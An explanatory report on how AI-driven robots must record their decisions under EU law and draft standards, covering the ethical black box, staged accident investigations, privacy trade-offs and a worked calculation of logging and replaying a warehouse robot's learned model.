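The Machinery Regulation does not cover all robots. It excludes cars and trucks, military machines, research machines for temporary use in laboratories, and most household appliances, such as robot vacuum cleaners.

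### What a machine has to record

Annex III of the regulation lists the safety requirements that a machine must meet. The broader of its two logging requirements says that control systems in general must have a "tracing log" of interventions and of the versions of safety software uploaded after the machine is on the market. The log must be available for five years after each upload. "Intervention" probably means a change to the machine's software or hardware, not an emergency stop, because another clause requires the machine to collect evidence of any "legitimate or illegitimate intervention" in its software. After an accident, the log should show whether someone had recently updated the robot's safety software.

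The other requirement applies only to machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that can operate with varying levels of autonomy. They must record "data on the safety related decision-making process" of any software-based system that performs a safety function and keep the data for one year.

Both records exist "exclusively to demonstrate the conformity" of the machine with the annex when a national authority makes a reasoned request. The regulation does not give an injured worker, a safety representative or the employer a right to see them.

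This restriction does not apply to information about the software the machine needs to operate safely. The machine must identify that software and be able to provide the information "at all times in an easily accessible form". A worker's lawyer could therefore find out which version the robot was running, a detail that companies in the United States could ask the road safety regulator to keep confidential.

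A clause on ergonomics comes closest to requiring machines to explain their actions. Where relevant, a self-evolving machine must communicate its planned actions to operators, "such as what it is going to do and why". For example, a robot might display "stopping: person ahead". But the clause doesn't require the robot to store the message, or the manufacturer to show that the stated reason is the real cause.

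### What "decision-making process" can mean for a neural network

The regulation's list of definitions doesn't include this phrase. Suppose a robot has a neural network that gives each camera image a score between 0 and 1 for the presence of a person in its path. A safety program stops the wheels when the score exceeds 0.5. The robot is travelling at 1.5 metres a second and can brake at 2 metres per second squared, so it needs 56 centimetres to stop. It hits a worker who is standing still, after the following scores:

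| Seconds before the worker's position | Distance left | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 120 cm | 0.22 |
| 0.6 | 90 cm | 0.31 |
| 0.4 | 60 cm | 0.38 |
| 0.2 | 30 cm | 0.71 |

The manufacturer could record only the outcome, a stop command issued with 30 centimetres left, or it could also record the scores, distances and threshold. With the second record, an authority could calculate that a threshold of 0.35 would have stopped the robot just in time, and ask who chose 0.5 and on what evidence. If the record also included the images, engineers could run the network on them again and test whether her clothing or the lighting had kept the score low. The most detailed record would also contain every number the network computed between image and score, though these numbers have no labels.

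All of these are arguably "data on" a decision-making process. The record's stated purpose is a good argument against keeping only a list of stops. Under the annex, errors in the control logic must not lead to hazardous situations, and an authority can't check this from such a list, because a robot that never detects a person leaves no entry. But a manufacturer that stores the scores without the images could reasonably claim to have complied, and could add that images of workers raise privacy problems.

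The phrase fits conventional software, such as the 737 MAX's MCAS, better because engineers wrote down the steps between input and output. With a neural network, the inputs and the score are only the start and end of the process.

### Learned models that the requirement misses

A network that keeps learning in the warehouse clearly has "self-evolving behaviour". A manufacturer may instead train the network beforehand and freeze it, as the European aviation regulator wants for aircraft. The regulation's definitions don't settle whether a frozen network counts, but its recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain a law's aims, lean towards excluding it. They mention machinery that "can learn to perform new actions" and risks from an intended evolution of a machine's behaviour during its life. On this reading, a robot with a frozen vision-language-action model might not have to record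 any safety decisions.

The record also covers only systems that perform a safety function, meaning one that serves to eliminate or reduce a risk. Suppose a learned model plans a robot's route, while a laser scanner with conventional software cuts the power whenever something comes too close. Only the scanner performs a safety function, so the required data would cover its decisions, such as "object in protective field, stop", even if the planner keeps learning. The data wouldn't show why the planner drove towards a worker.

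Some accidents may not involve a safety system. If a robot arm with a learned model leaves a heavy box on the edge of a shelf and the box falls on someone ten minutes later, there may have been nothing to trigger the scanner.

Keeping the learned model out of the safety function is usually sensible, because engineers can test a simple scanner much more thoroughly than a large neural network. It also means the manufacturer doesn't have to record the model's decisions, even though the model controls most of what the robot does.

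### The AI Act's logs and its right to an explanation

An AI system can be high-risk under the AI Act in two ways. It may have a use listed in an annex to the act, such as selecting job applicants. Or it may be a product, or a safety component of one, if certain EU product laws cover the product and require an outside body to assess it.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime (European Commission, *Article 12*). The logs must cover events that help identify risks, monitor the system after sale, and let its user (the "deployer" in the act) monitor its operation. The act gives a specific minimum list only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database, and not for robots. The required items include the start and end of each session and the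 input data that produced a match, according to *EU AI Act* (2025), an article by the German engineering association VDE.

Articles 19 and 26 require the provider and the deployer to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise. This minimum is half as long as the Machinery Regulation's retention period for records of safety decisions.

Article 86 gives people a narrow right to "clear and meaningful explanations". It applies when a deployer bases a decision on a high-risk system's output and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The system must fall under the act's list of sensitive uses, and systems for critical infrastructure are exempt. The deployer has to explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision, but not how the model arrived at its output.

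A robot's movement is not a decision of this kind. Under Article 86, a worker could ask for an explanation if a warehouse used a listed AI system to decide to dismiss her, but not if a robot there broke her foot.

### What changed in 2026

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main duties for high-risk systems because the standards and national authorities weren't ready. Their start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed sensitive uses, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products. Article 86 was not postponed, but it probably has little practical effect until the rules defining the systems it covers start to apply.

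The same law moved machinery to a different section of the AI Act's list of product laws, so the act's logging articles no longer apply directly to AI in machinery. Instead, the European Commission must add corresponding requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are detailed rules that it adopts under powers from the main law. These must apply by 2 August 2028. The AI Act still applies directly to surgical robots, because medical devices remain in the section that machinery left.

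The official reason was to avoid overlapping rules. EUROGIP, a French occupational safety organisation, says in its guide *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* that a manufacturer in principle no longer needs a separate assessment under the AI Act.

Trade union officials Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, object that this leaves workers' protection uncertain for two years. They describe a forklift whose AI-controlled emergency brake fails to recognise a colleague, with no record that would let the driver or a safety representative find out why. Their point about access is strong, because even where the Machinery Regulation requires a record of the brake's decisions, neither the driver nor the safety representative has a right to see it.

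The delay is a weaker reason not to move machinery, because AI in other products also has until August 2028. The Machinery Regulation will itself require two logs from January 2027. The risk is that the Commission misses its deadline or writes weaker requirements.

The delegated acts must reflect the AI Act's technical requirements, including Article 12, and its rules on quality management, keeping logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. The rule on incidents could be especially useful to investigators. It requires a provider investigating a serious incident to inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. If this carries over, a robot maker could not install new software that might affect that evaluation after a serious accident until it had informed the authorities.

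The list does not include Article 26, which requires deployers to keep logs, or Article 86. A warehouse that stores its robots' data on its own server may therefore have no duty under these rules to keep that data.

The new requirements will also apply only to high-risk machinery AI. The 2026 definition of a safety component includes any component whose failure endangers people's health and safety, so a learned route planner could qualify. But the product must also require an outside assessment, which the Machinery Regulation makes compulsory for machine-learning systems when they perform safety functions. A robot with a learned planner and a conventional scanner could therefore fall outside the AI logging rules as well.

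### The unfinished standards

Article 12 leaves providers to work out which events are relevant, so much depends on technical standards. The main one is ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI system logging. The draft in *Artificial intelligence* (2025), published by the European standards bodies CEN-CENELEC, lists a time, a source, an event code, the data itself and an indication of severity as the typical parts of a log entry. Logs may contain sensor data, outputs, decisions and snapshots of the model's state, but the draft does not require all of these.

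Risk determines what a provider must log. The provider has to explain and justify its criteria for choosing which events are relevant, the accuracy of its timestamps, and limits on memory and processing power. It must also specify what happens when the log's memory is full. With this documentation, an auditor could more easily challenge a gap in the log.

The draft groups the triggers for logging under normal operation, automated monitoring and human oversight. The triggers include software errors, unusual inputs, suspected attacks and "model drift", a change in how well a model performs over time. The draft has no separate heading for collisions or near misses, though a provider that takes the risk assessment seriously would presumably log both. But a robot that fails to notice a worker may produce no error, unusual input or intervention until it hits her, so continuous recording is more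 useful for such failures than a list of triggers.

The draft requires traceability between events only if it is necessary to manage risk, relevant to the system's purpose and technically feasible. It defines an audit as independent, but a note to the definition includes an organisation's internal audits. VDE reports that third parties need permission to access the logs and must guarantee that they will store them securely and delete them when they no longer need them.

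Neither ISO/IEC 24970 nor its European version is final. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported in June that the ISO/IEC standard had reached its final draft, and ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* still listed it as a final draft in September. The European bodies give June 2027 as the publication date for their version.

A companion European standard, prEN 18229-1, is meant to connect this technical work to the AI Act. National standards bodies received the draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), for comment in May. The comment period ended on 27 July, according to the stage dates in ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the Serbian standards institute's entry for the draft. Once the EU officially recognises such a standard, systems that comply with it are presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. Until the Machinery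 Regulation has its own AI standards, robot makers may rely on those for the AI Act.

### Getting the records through a court

Directive (EU) 2024/2853, the new Product Liability Directive, applies to products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for EU countries to write it into national law. It makes manufacturers liable for defective products even if they were not careless, and it explicitly treats software as a product.

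Under Article 9, an injured person who presents enough facts and evidence to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets. The court can also require the manufacturer to present the evidence in a form that is easy to access and understand. Such an order would have helped the victims' lawyers in the Key Largo case, who needed a hacker to find the crash data.

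If the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence, Article 10 requires the court to presume that the product was defective, though the manufacturer can try to prove otherwise. The same presumption applies if the product breached a mandatory safety requirement intended to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. According to the directive's recitals, the presumption covers products that lack the legally required means of logging their operation, so a robot maker that leaves out a compulsory recorder may find it harder to defend itself in court.

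A claimant may be unable to show what went wrong even after the manufacturer hands over all its evidence. The court must then presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The directive's recitals give the inner workings of an AI system as an example of something a claimant might otherwise have to explain. The manufacturer can therefore be held liable even when nobody can explain why the machine acted as it did.

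### An accident in 2028

A manufacturer sells the robot with the camera and the 0.5 threshold to a warehouse in September 2027. On 10 October 2028 it hits the worker and breaks her foot. Assume that its network counts as self-evolving and performs a safety function, and that the manufacturer recorded the scores but not the images. The delegated acts did not yet apply when the robot was sold, so the main records are these:

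| Record | Minimum period | Who may demand it | What it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current safety software | While the machine is in use | No stated restriction | Whether someone can reproduce the output |
| Interventions and software uploads | 5 years after an upload | National authority | Whether someone can reproduce the output |
| Data on safety decisions | 1 year | National authority | What happened, and part of what the robot took in and put out |
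| Technical documentation | 10 years | National authority | Part of why it happened |
| Other data the manufacturer has kept | None | A court, at the worker's request | Depends on the data |

An authority that asks in time can establish that the robot ordered a stop 30 centimetres from the worker. It also gets the network's outputs, but not the images that produced them. Without them it can't replay the decision, even though it knows which software version was running. The documentation may help explain the decision by showing why the engineers chose a threshold of 0.5, but nothing in the table shows why the network gave a clearly visible person a score of 0.38.

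The worker can't directly demand the safety data from the authority's list, so she would probably go to court. There the manufacturer might object that the data exists "exclusively" to demonstrate conformity. Her lawyers could reply that the word limits the purpose of the compulsory recording and doesn't restrict what a court may order. The argument for disclosure seems stronger because the directive covers any relevant evidence at the defendant's disposal, but courts haven't settled the point yet.

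She also has to act quickly. The directive gives her three years to sue from the time she knows of the injury, the defect and who is responsible, so she could still bring a claim in October 2031. But the manufacturer may delete the safety data in October 2029. If it deletes the data lawfully, it can argue that it has no evidence to disclose, and the court might not presume a defect from its failure to disclose any.

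The employer may hold the most useful evidence, such as video from the warehouse ceiling or data on the server that directs the robots, but the directive's disclosure rule applies to the defendant, normally the manufacturer. A proposed AI Liability Directive would have let courts order users of high-risk AI, as well as providers, to disclose and preserve evidence, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025. The worker has to rely on her own country's procedural law to get the employer's recordings.

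## The ethical black box: a recorder proposed for robots

The EU's logging rules for machinery leave manufacturers to decide most of what a robot stores. A more uniform approach was proposed a decade before those rules take effect by Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics at the University of the West of England, and Marina Jirotka, a professor of human-centred computing at Oxford. They want every robot to carry the equivalent of a flight data recorder. In *The case for an ethical black box* (2017), they argued that a continuous record of sensor data and internal states would be critical to discovering why a robot had caused an accident, and that the public was unlikely to trust robots without such a recorder. In UWE Bristol's *Robots. What could possibly go wrong?*, Winfield also says that the law should require the device.

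The word "ethical" mainly expresses the view that deploying robots among people without a recorder would be irresponsible. Some experimental robots have an "ethical governor", a program that checks planned actions against moral rules. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) proposes that the recorder also store the governor's internal states, so that an investigator could discover exactly why it made a wrong decision. That is plausible for a program that applies written rules one after another, but a learned model has no such steps to store.

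### The draft standard and a sample record

*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) presents a first draft of an open standard, free to read and use, for robots designed to interact with people. The recorder can be a program in the robot's controller or on a connected computer. Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so recording cannot affect the robot's behaviour.

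The recorder holds one description of the robot, including its manufacturer and the contact details of a responsible person, and one index of the stored data. The rest of the memory is for operational records. When it is full, new records overwrite the oldest. An operational record can contain:

| Type of data | Fields |
|---|---|
| Time | Recorder's date and time, robot's own clock |
| Movement | Commanded and actual value for each motor |
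| Sensors | Touch, infrared, line-following, gyroscope, accelerometer, temperature |
| Sound and images | Microphone clip, camera still |
| Conversation | Command from the user, robot's reply |
| Decision | Numerical code, reason in words |
| Condition | Battery level, Wi-Fi status |
| Other | Manufacturer's own field, checksum |

The draft includes this sample from a small wheeled robot with eight infrared sensors, slightly condensed here:

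| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| ebbD | 2022:04:20 | Date |
| ebbT | 16:40:20:000 | Time |
| batL | 255 | Battery level |
| actV | 001:-175.54 | Angle of left wheel |
| actV | 002:102.09 | Angle of right wheel |
| irSe | 006:0.23 | Infrared sensor 6 |
| irSe | 007:0.15 | Infrared sensor 7 |
| irSe | 0.05 each | The other six infrared sensors |
| decC | 0020:obstacle detected | Turn left, because of an obstacle on the right |
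| wifi | 1:255 | Connected |
| chkS | CFA3569A | Checksum |

An investigator can compare the robot's stated reason with its sensor data. Sensors 6 and 7 gave higher readings than the others, which fits an obstacle on the right if those two sensors face that way. But the sample contains only the actual wheel angles, not the commanded ones, so it can't show whether the wheels turned as commanded. Investigators of the Ethiopian Airlines crash needed both kinds of data.

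The draft's field for commanded values is optional, as are all the sensor, motor and decision fields. This is understandable because robots have different parts, but a manufacturer could comply with records that contain little more than the time. The manufacturer also chooses what each decision code means and may leave the reason for a decision blank.

The suggested default is to record data from the motors and short-range sensors every two seconds and a camera image every ten. A warehouse robot moving at 1.5 metres a second travels 3 metres between data records and 15 metres between images. The robot in the EU example could have made its entire approach to the worker between two records.

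Replay would be impossible at these rates, and the draft has no dedicated field for the version of the control software. The record is also not a tamper-evident log. Its checksum, a short number computed from the record's contents, reveals accidental damage, but the draft specifies a non-cryptographic one, so someone who alters a record can compute a new checksum. Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, count tamper-evident logs among the things that make an AI system accountable. Winfield (2022), in *A Draft Open Standard for an Ethical Black Box*, calls the draft incomplete and invites comments.

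### How IEEE 7001 grades transparency

IEEE 7001-2021, a standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, treats a recorder as one of several ways to inform people about a robot. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *IEEE P7001*, describe the draft version. It has a separate scale from 0 to 5 for each of five audiences: users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. Here are the levels for two of them, as they apply to robots:

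| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual that explains how the robot behaves | A recording of the robot's surroundings before and during an accident |
| 2 | An interactive manual or simulation | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and motor outputs |
| 3 | A function that answers "why did you just do that?" | A log in a standard format that includes high-level decisions |
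| 4 | A function that answers "what would you do if…?" | The reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Not defined | Tools for visualising the log |

Each of the investigators' levels adds to the ones below it. Level 1 helps to answer the first audit question, what happened. Level 2 covers what the machine took in and put out, and level 4 addresses why the machine acted. No level requires the maker to make it possible to replay the software.

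The standard defines transparency as the transfer of honest information relevant to the causes of an action. An assessor can easily see that a log contains reasons, but would have to experiment on a learned model to find out whether those reasons faithfully explain the model's actions. Winfield and colleagues acknowledge that an explanation generated by the system could introduce errors. They also ask whether a neural network is transparent if people can inspect every part of it but still not understand its behaviour.

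A system complies if it reaches level 1 for a single audience, so a robot with a good manual and no recorder could qualify. A maker is therefore supposed to state the level for each audience, not just claim compliance. In one example, a hospital cleaning robot needs level 3 for investigators, but level 4 isn't essential because the robot has few behaviours and doesn't learn. By that reasoning, a robot with a large learned model should reach level 4, which is much harder to do for such a robot than for the cleaning robot.

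### Three staged accidents

Winfield and Jirotka tested the recorder in RoboTIPS, a research project that began in 2019. The team staged accidents with volunteers, most of whom knew only their own roles. Investigators who had not seen the accidents then interviewed the witnesses and read the recorder's data.

The first scenario involved Pepper, a wheeled humanoid robot, in the home of an elderly person. A neighbour found the resident on the kitchen floor. The robot was wandering about and had failed to call for help. The team ran a pilot in April 2022 and the full event that July. According to RoboTIPS (2025), the investigators correctly deduced the robot's part in the accident both times. Winfield withheld the pilot's detailed findings so that the team could reuse the scenario.

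In June 2023, the team staged only the investigation of a second case, about a girl who had become addicted to her robot dog. The investigators used the recorder and the testimony to find the cause, a software virus that had changed the toy's behaviour.

The third case is the best documented. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes a scenario about Paul, a warehouse worker who wears an exoskeleton, a motorised frame that helps him lift boxes. He gets into a scuffle with a colleague, Mike, who falls and hurts his back. Mike says Paul used the exoskeleton's strength to push him, and Paul denies it. Paul then returns to work alone against his manager's advice, and a supervisor later finds him unconscious on the floor. Paul says a box fell on him and the exoskeleton stopped him from protecting his face. The manager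 suspects Paul was upset and made a wrong movement.

The recorder was set up to log 12 values every second: four from sensors on Paul's arm muscles, two commands to the elbow motors, and the position, torque and temperature of each elbow. Because of an unplanned fault, it missed the muscle data.

Every reading went to zero when Paul fell. The investigators correctly concluded, with high confidence, that the exoskeleton had lost power. The organisers had disconnected it. Winfield and colleagues call the zeros "clear and unambiguous evidence", which is too strong, because zeros could also mean that the recorder had failed, as emerged in the debriefing. The team therefore recommended a "heartbeat", a regular entry confirming that the robot is switched on and working. The paramedic's difficulty in moving Paul's arm made a power loss more likely, but that evidence came from a witness, not the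 recorder. The 12 readings also didn't include the battery level, so investigators couldn't tell from the record whether the battery was empty or a cable was disconnected.

The investigators could not establish what happened in the scuffle. The recorder showed no arm movement at the time, which suggested that Paul had not pushed Mike, but without the muscle data they had little confidence in this. A shove can also take less than a second, so the recorder could have missed one between two readings.

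The investigators found the data hard to understand and asked for graphs or an animated playback. They thought they should have read the log before the interviews so they could ask more specific questions. But they warned that a log can be persuasive and misleading because it records only part of what happened.

One advantage of staging an accident is that the organisers know what happened. However, no second team tried to solve the same cases without the recorder, so the tests don't show how much it added to the interviews. The project was also testing its own invention. Carl Macrae, who led the exoskeleton investigation, had helped write the project's framework for such investigations, *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020). Pepper followed a pre-programmed routine, so its accident provides little evidence of how well the recorder would help investigators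 explain the actions of a learned model.

### Why most robots carry no such recorder

Robot safety standards concentrate on preventing accidents. The main one for industrial robots is ISO 10218, and its first part, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), covers the design of the robot itself. Its table of contents has headings for emergency stops, speed limits, power loss and cybersecurity, but none for logging or event recording, though another clause might still require some record. This part also excludes healthcare robots, consumer products and service robots in public places, so it wouldn't apply to Pepper in someone's kitchen. The EU's Machinery Regulation will require some logs, but not a common recorder.

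In 2025, ISO began work on a separate standard for humanoids, ISO 25785-1, which covers industrial robots that stay upright by constantly correcting their balance. An IEEE study group on humanoids recommended in the same year that new standards focus on classification, stability and interaction with people. Data recording was not one of its main areas, although balance creates a particular need for it. Cutting the power to a conventional robot arm usually stops it safely, but a two-legged robot that loses power may fall on someone. A humanoid's recorder would therefore need its own battery, because if it lost power with the robot, the record would end before the fall, as it did before the Jeju Air crash.

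Robots also lack the institutions that make flight recorders useful. Winfield and colleagues found no established process for investigating accidents with social robots, and few statistics that could persuade a legislator to create one. A search of a US workplace safety database going back to 1984 returned 43 robot accidents, 29 of them fatal, while another US agency had counted 61 robot-related deaths between 1992 and 2015. The team considers accidents with social robots much more likely, because they work close to untrained people in unpredictable surroundings. This forecast is reasonable, but flight recorder rules were supported by well-documented crashes. In *Paris conference on Safe and Ethical AI* (Winfield, 2025), Winfield welcomes a call for mandatory incident reports, which he had lobbied for. Such reports could supply the missing statistics.

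### The privacy objection

A recorder in a home, hospital ward or workplace also records the people there. According to The Next Web (2022), the team intends the recorder to store all the information a robot acts on. The article gives the example of a care robot that might have failed to hear a call for help over a loud fan. An investigator could check this using the microphone recording, but the microphone would also pick up private conversations.

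Employers can use the record to supervise workers. The exoskeleton's data could show how often each worker lifts something and how hard their muscles work. In the staged accident, investigators used the data to consider whether one employee had assaulted another, which is a disciplinary question as well as a safety question.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) doesn't forbid such a recorder, but a company must have a legal basis and a specific purpose for collecting personal data, collect no more than it needs, and delete the data when it no longer needs them. Health data from a hospital ward get extra protection. A family that uses a robot for purely domestic purposes is exempt, but a manufacturer that receives the recordings on its own servers isn't. Employers can rarely rely on consent as their legal basis, because workers may not feel free to refuse. In Germany, an employer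 also needs the works council's agreement to introduce technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance.

The GDPR, a data protection law, can also help an injured person obtain evidence, because it lets people request a copy of their personal data. A worker hit by a robot might get images of herself without going to court, although the company could object that other people's privacy or its trade secrets limit what it must hand over.

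### Safeguards and the evidence they remove

A short buffer, which constantly overwrites itself and keeps its contents only after a trigger, prevents a robot from building up months of recordings. It works well for collisions that the robot detects. But suppose an elderly woman falls at two o'clock, the care robot doesn't detect it, and a neighbour arrives at five. Investigators would need to understand why the robot missed the fall, but because it did, nothing would have triggered the recorder, and a ten-minute buffer would have overwritten the data long before the neighbour arrived. In the exoskeleton case, a buffer saved after Paul's fall might no longer have included the earlier scuffle.

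Encryption preserves all the evidence as long as the right person has the key. If only the manufacturer has it, investigators depend on the manufacturer, as the victims' lawyers did in the Key Largo case. If only the resident has it, the record may be unreadable after her death. Splitting the key between the owner and an independent body would prevent either from reading the data alone, but losing either part could make the record unreadable.

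A rule that allows access only after an incident would keep employers from browsing the data. It would also keep safety engineers from finding near misses, unless those counted as incidents. Some harms also have no obvious starting point. The girl's addiction to her robot dog developed through ordinary play, so investigators might need weeks of data from before anyone noticed a problem.

The specification for the hospital cleaning robot goes further and excludes all personal data from the log. The robot could store "person, 2 metres ahead" without an image, which is enough to check whether the robot slowed down. However, the log would not show a person the robot had failed to detect.

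Aviation rules leave the cockpit recording intact and restrict its use. A similar law for robots could require the recorder to keep images and sound for a fixed period, bar employers from using them to discipline or rank workers, and let only accident investigators and courts unlock them. This would preserve more evidence than a short buffer or a log without images, but people would have to trust that nobody will misuse recordings of their homes. The law would also require an independent body to hold the keys and investigate accidents, and most countries have no such body for robots.

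## A worked example: recording every decision of one warehouse robot

The draft standard for the ethical black box suggests one data record every two seconds. A robot that runs a learned model five times a second makes ten decisions in that time, and most of them would leave no record. Keeping them all takes little storage, as long as someone can later rerun the model on the recorded inputs, but checking the decisions is much harder than storing them.

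### The data from one shift

Consider a wheeled robot with two arms that moves boxes for an eight-hour shift, or 28,800 seconds. A vision-language-action model (VLA) controls it. The calculation rests on these assumptions:

- The model runs five times a second, or 144,000 times a shift, and each run counts as one decision.
- Three cameras each film 30 frames a second at 1,280 by 720 pixels, with 3 bytes per pixel. The model receives a reduced image of 224 by 224 pixels from each camera.
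- Each of the 30 joints reports its position, speed and torque 500 times a second, as three 4-byte values.
- The model has 26 layers. In each layer it computes 2,048 numbers of 2 bytes for every token, and it processes 800 tokens per run. Tokens are the small pieces into which the model divides images and text.

| Data | Calculation | Per shift |
|---|---|---|
| Raw video | 1,280 × 720 × 3 bytes × 30 frames × 3 cameras × 28,800 seconds | 7.2 TB |
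| Images as the model receives them | 224 × 224 × 3 bytes × 3 cameras × 144,000 runs | 65 GB |
| Joint data | 30 joints × 3 values × 4 bytes × 500 readings × 28,800 seconds | 5.2 GB |
| Activations, the numbers the network computes between input and output | 26 layers × 2,048 × 800 tokens × 2 bytes × 144,000 runs | 12.3 TB |

A recorder would have to write 426 megabytes a second to keep the activations. Over a year of 250 shifts, the activations would fill about 3,100 terabytes, compared with 16 for the reduced images.

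Ordinary video compression, at 5 megabits a second per camera, would shrink the raw footage to about 54 gigabytes. It discards detail, so nobody could recover the exact pixels that the model received. The compressed video is still worth keeping for human viewers, because the model's images have one-eighteenth as many pixels as the original footage. A hand 20 pixels wide in the original is three or four pixels wide in the model's image, so an investigator who sees the hand clearly in the video can't assume that the model could.

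Most of these assumptions are close to the values used in published models. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026), an entry in a robotics competition, uses three cameras and images of 224 by 224 pixels. *D²-VLA* (2026) describes a model that divides each such image into patches of 14 by 14 pixels. This gives 16 × 16 = 256 tokens per image and 768 for three cameras, which leaves 32 of the assumed 800 for a short instruction.

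The assumed number of layers is too high. The model in *π₀.₅* (2025) has the assumed width of 2,048 but only 18 layers, the same number as its predecessor in *π₀* (2024). With 18 layers, the activations come to 59 megabytes a run and 8.5 terabytes a shift.

That figure covers only the large part of the π₀.₅ model, which processes images and text. A smaller part, the "action expert", turns random noise into 50 future actions. It has 18 layers with 1,024 numbers per token, and it repeats its calculation at every refinement step. *MambaAct* (2026) describes ten steps as a common choice. With ten steps, recording the action expert adds about 18 megabytes a run and brings the total to 11.1 terabytes a shift. Each layer of the large part also widens to 16,384 numbers per token in the middle, and recording those would take another 68 terabytes. A demand to record "all activations" is therefore ambiguous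 unless it specifies which ones.

Five runs a second may also be an overestimate. In *Retriever*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran π₀.₅ about twice a second on a two-armed robot and sent 200 commands a second to its motors. At two runs a second, the model's images would take up 26 gigabytes a shift.

### Replay instead of storage

Nobody has to store the activations if an exact replay is possible. A neural network is a fixed calculation, so the same inputs, random noise and learned weights give the same activations, provided that the computer does the arithmetic in the same way. To study the ten seconds before an accident, an auditor could recompute 50 runs and obtain about 4 gigabytes of activations. An exact replay needs the following:

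- **Inputs.** The recorder has to keep the reduced images, the instruction and the joint readings exactly as the model received them.
- **Weights.** By the figures in *Running VLAs at Real-time Speed* (2025), a model like π₀ has about 3.3 billion. At 2 bytes each they take up 6.6 gigabytes, and the manufacturer needs to store them only once per version.
- **Software.** This includes the program that runs the model, the libraries it depends on and the settings for both.
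- **Randomness.** If the noise consists of 50 actions with 32 numbers of 4 bytes each, it takes up 0.9 gigabytes a shift. An 8-byte seed per run would need only about 1 megabyte, but it works only if the software in the replay turns the seed into the same noise.
- **Timing.** The log has to show which image and which joint readings each run used, and when its output became available to the motors.

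The recorder should also store the model's outputs so that the auditor can compare them with the replay. The outputs add 0.9 gigabytes, which brings the total to about 72 gigabytes a shift, or 18 terabytes a year. A year of logs fits on one large hard drive. EU machinery rules require manufacturers of some robots to keep data on safety decisions for one year, and they could keep a complete replay log for the same period.

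Timing can affect which image the model uses. Suppose images arrive at 0.10, 0.20 and 0.35 seconds and the model starts a run at 0.50 seconds. It should use the latest image, but on a busy computer that image may still be in a queue, so the model uses the one from 0.20 seconds. A log of every image and every output would not show this without links between them. Zhao and colleagues therefore record the identity of every input a program used, along with the time of each step and the random seeds or outputs.

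They tested their method on a simulated bouncing ball, where a small difference in timing can change the moment of impact. The order of events was identical in all 100 runs, but it varied with ordinary message passing and simulated delays. The experiment supports their approach to timing, but a bouncing ball is much simpler than a robot, and their guarantee doesn't cover the exact arithmetic of the graphics chips (GPUs) that run large models.

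Some models, such as the one in *D²-VLA*, also have a memory of earlier images. The auditor must then restore that memory or replay the task from the beginning.

### Why a replay can give a different output

Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,230, 4 and 4. If it starts from the left, it rounds 1,230 + 4 = 1,234 to 1,230, and adding the other 4 gives 1,230 again. If it adds the small numbers first, it rounds 1,230 + 8 = 1,238 to 1,240. Real chips keep more digits, but a large model performs billions of such additions.

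Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from September 2025, showed that in language models the differences come mainly from servers processing requests in batches. For efficiency, the software splits up the additions differently depending on the size of the batch, which can change the result. The batch size depends on how many other people are using the server. Many engineers had blamed the many processors in a GPU finishing in an unpredictable order, but repeating the same matrix multiplication on the same chip normally gives exactly the same result.

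The company sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large language model 1,000 times, with settings that always select the most probable next token. It got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". After the company kept the order of the additions constant, all 1,000 responses were identical.

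Rounding probably matters less for a robot model that outputs numbers than for a language model. It can change which word a language model chooses, which affects everything the model writes afterwards. A small rounding error in a wheel speed usually stays small. In a replay, each run also starts from recorded inputs, so errors don't build up from one run to the next. But rounding can still matter if a later program applies a threshold. For example, if the robot stops when a score exceeds 0.5, a rounding difference that changes the score from 0.49999 to 0.50001 makes it stop.

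Unrecorded noise is probably a bigger problem. *Understanding the Impact of Geometric Foundation Models on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested a robot model repeatedly in the same simulated scenes without fixing its noise. Even the average success rate over several runs fluctuated by 2 to 3%.

Changing the hardware can also alter the result. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found significant differences in language models' responses when the number or version of the GPUs changed. *Robot World Models Are Not Invariant to How the Actions Are Written* (2026) recorded the type of device along with the seed because one measure varied by 2 to 4% between a CPU and a GPU.

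A robot maker has the least control when the model runs on another company's server. That company chooses the hardware and how requests are batched, and it may withdraw the model. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) records such a model's output rather than trying to reproduce it, and reports how often a repeated call leads to the same action. An auditor can use the recorded outputs to replay the rest of the robot's software, but can't verify that the model produced those outputs.

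### The cost of exact replay

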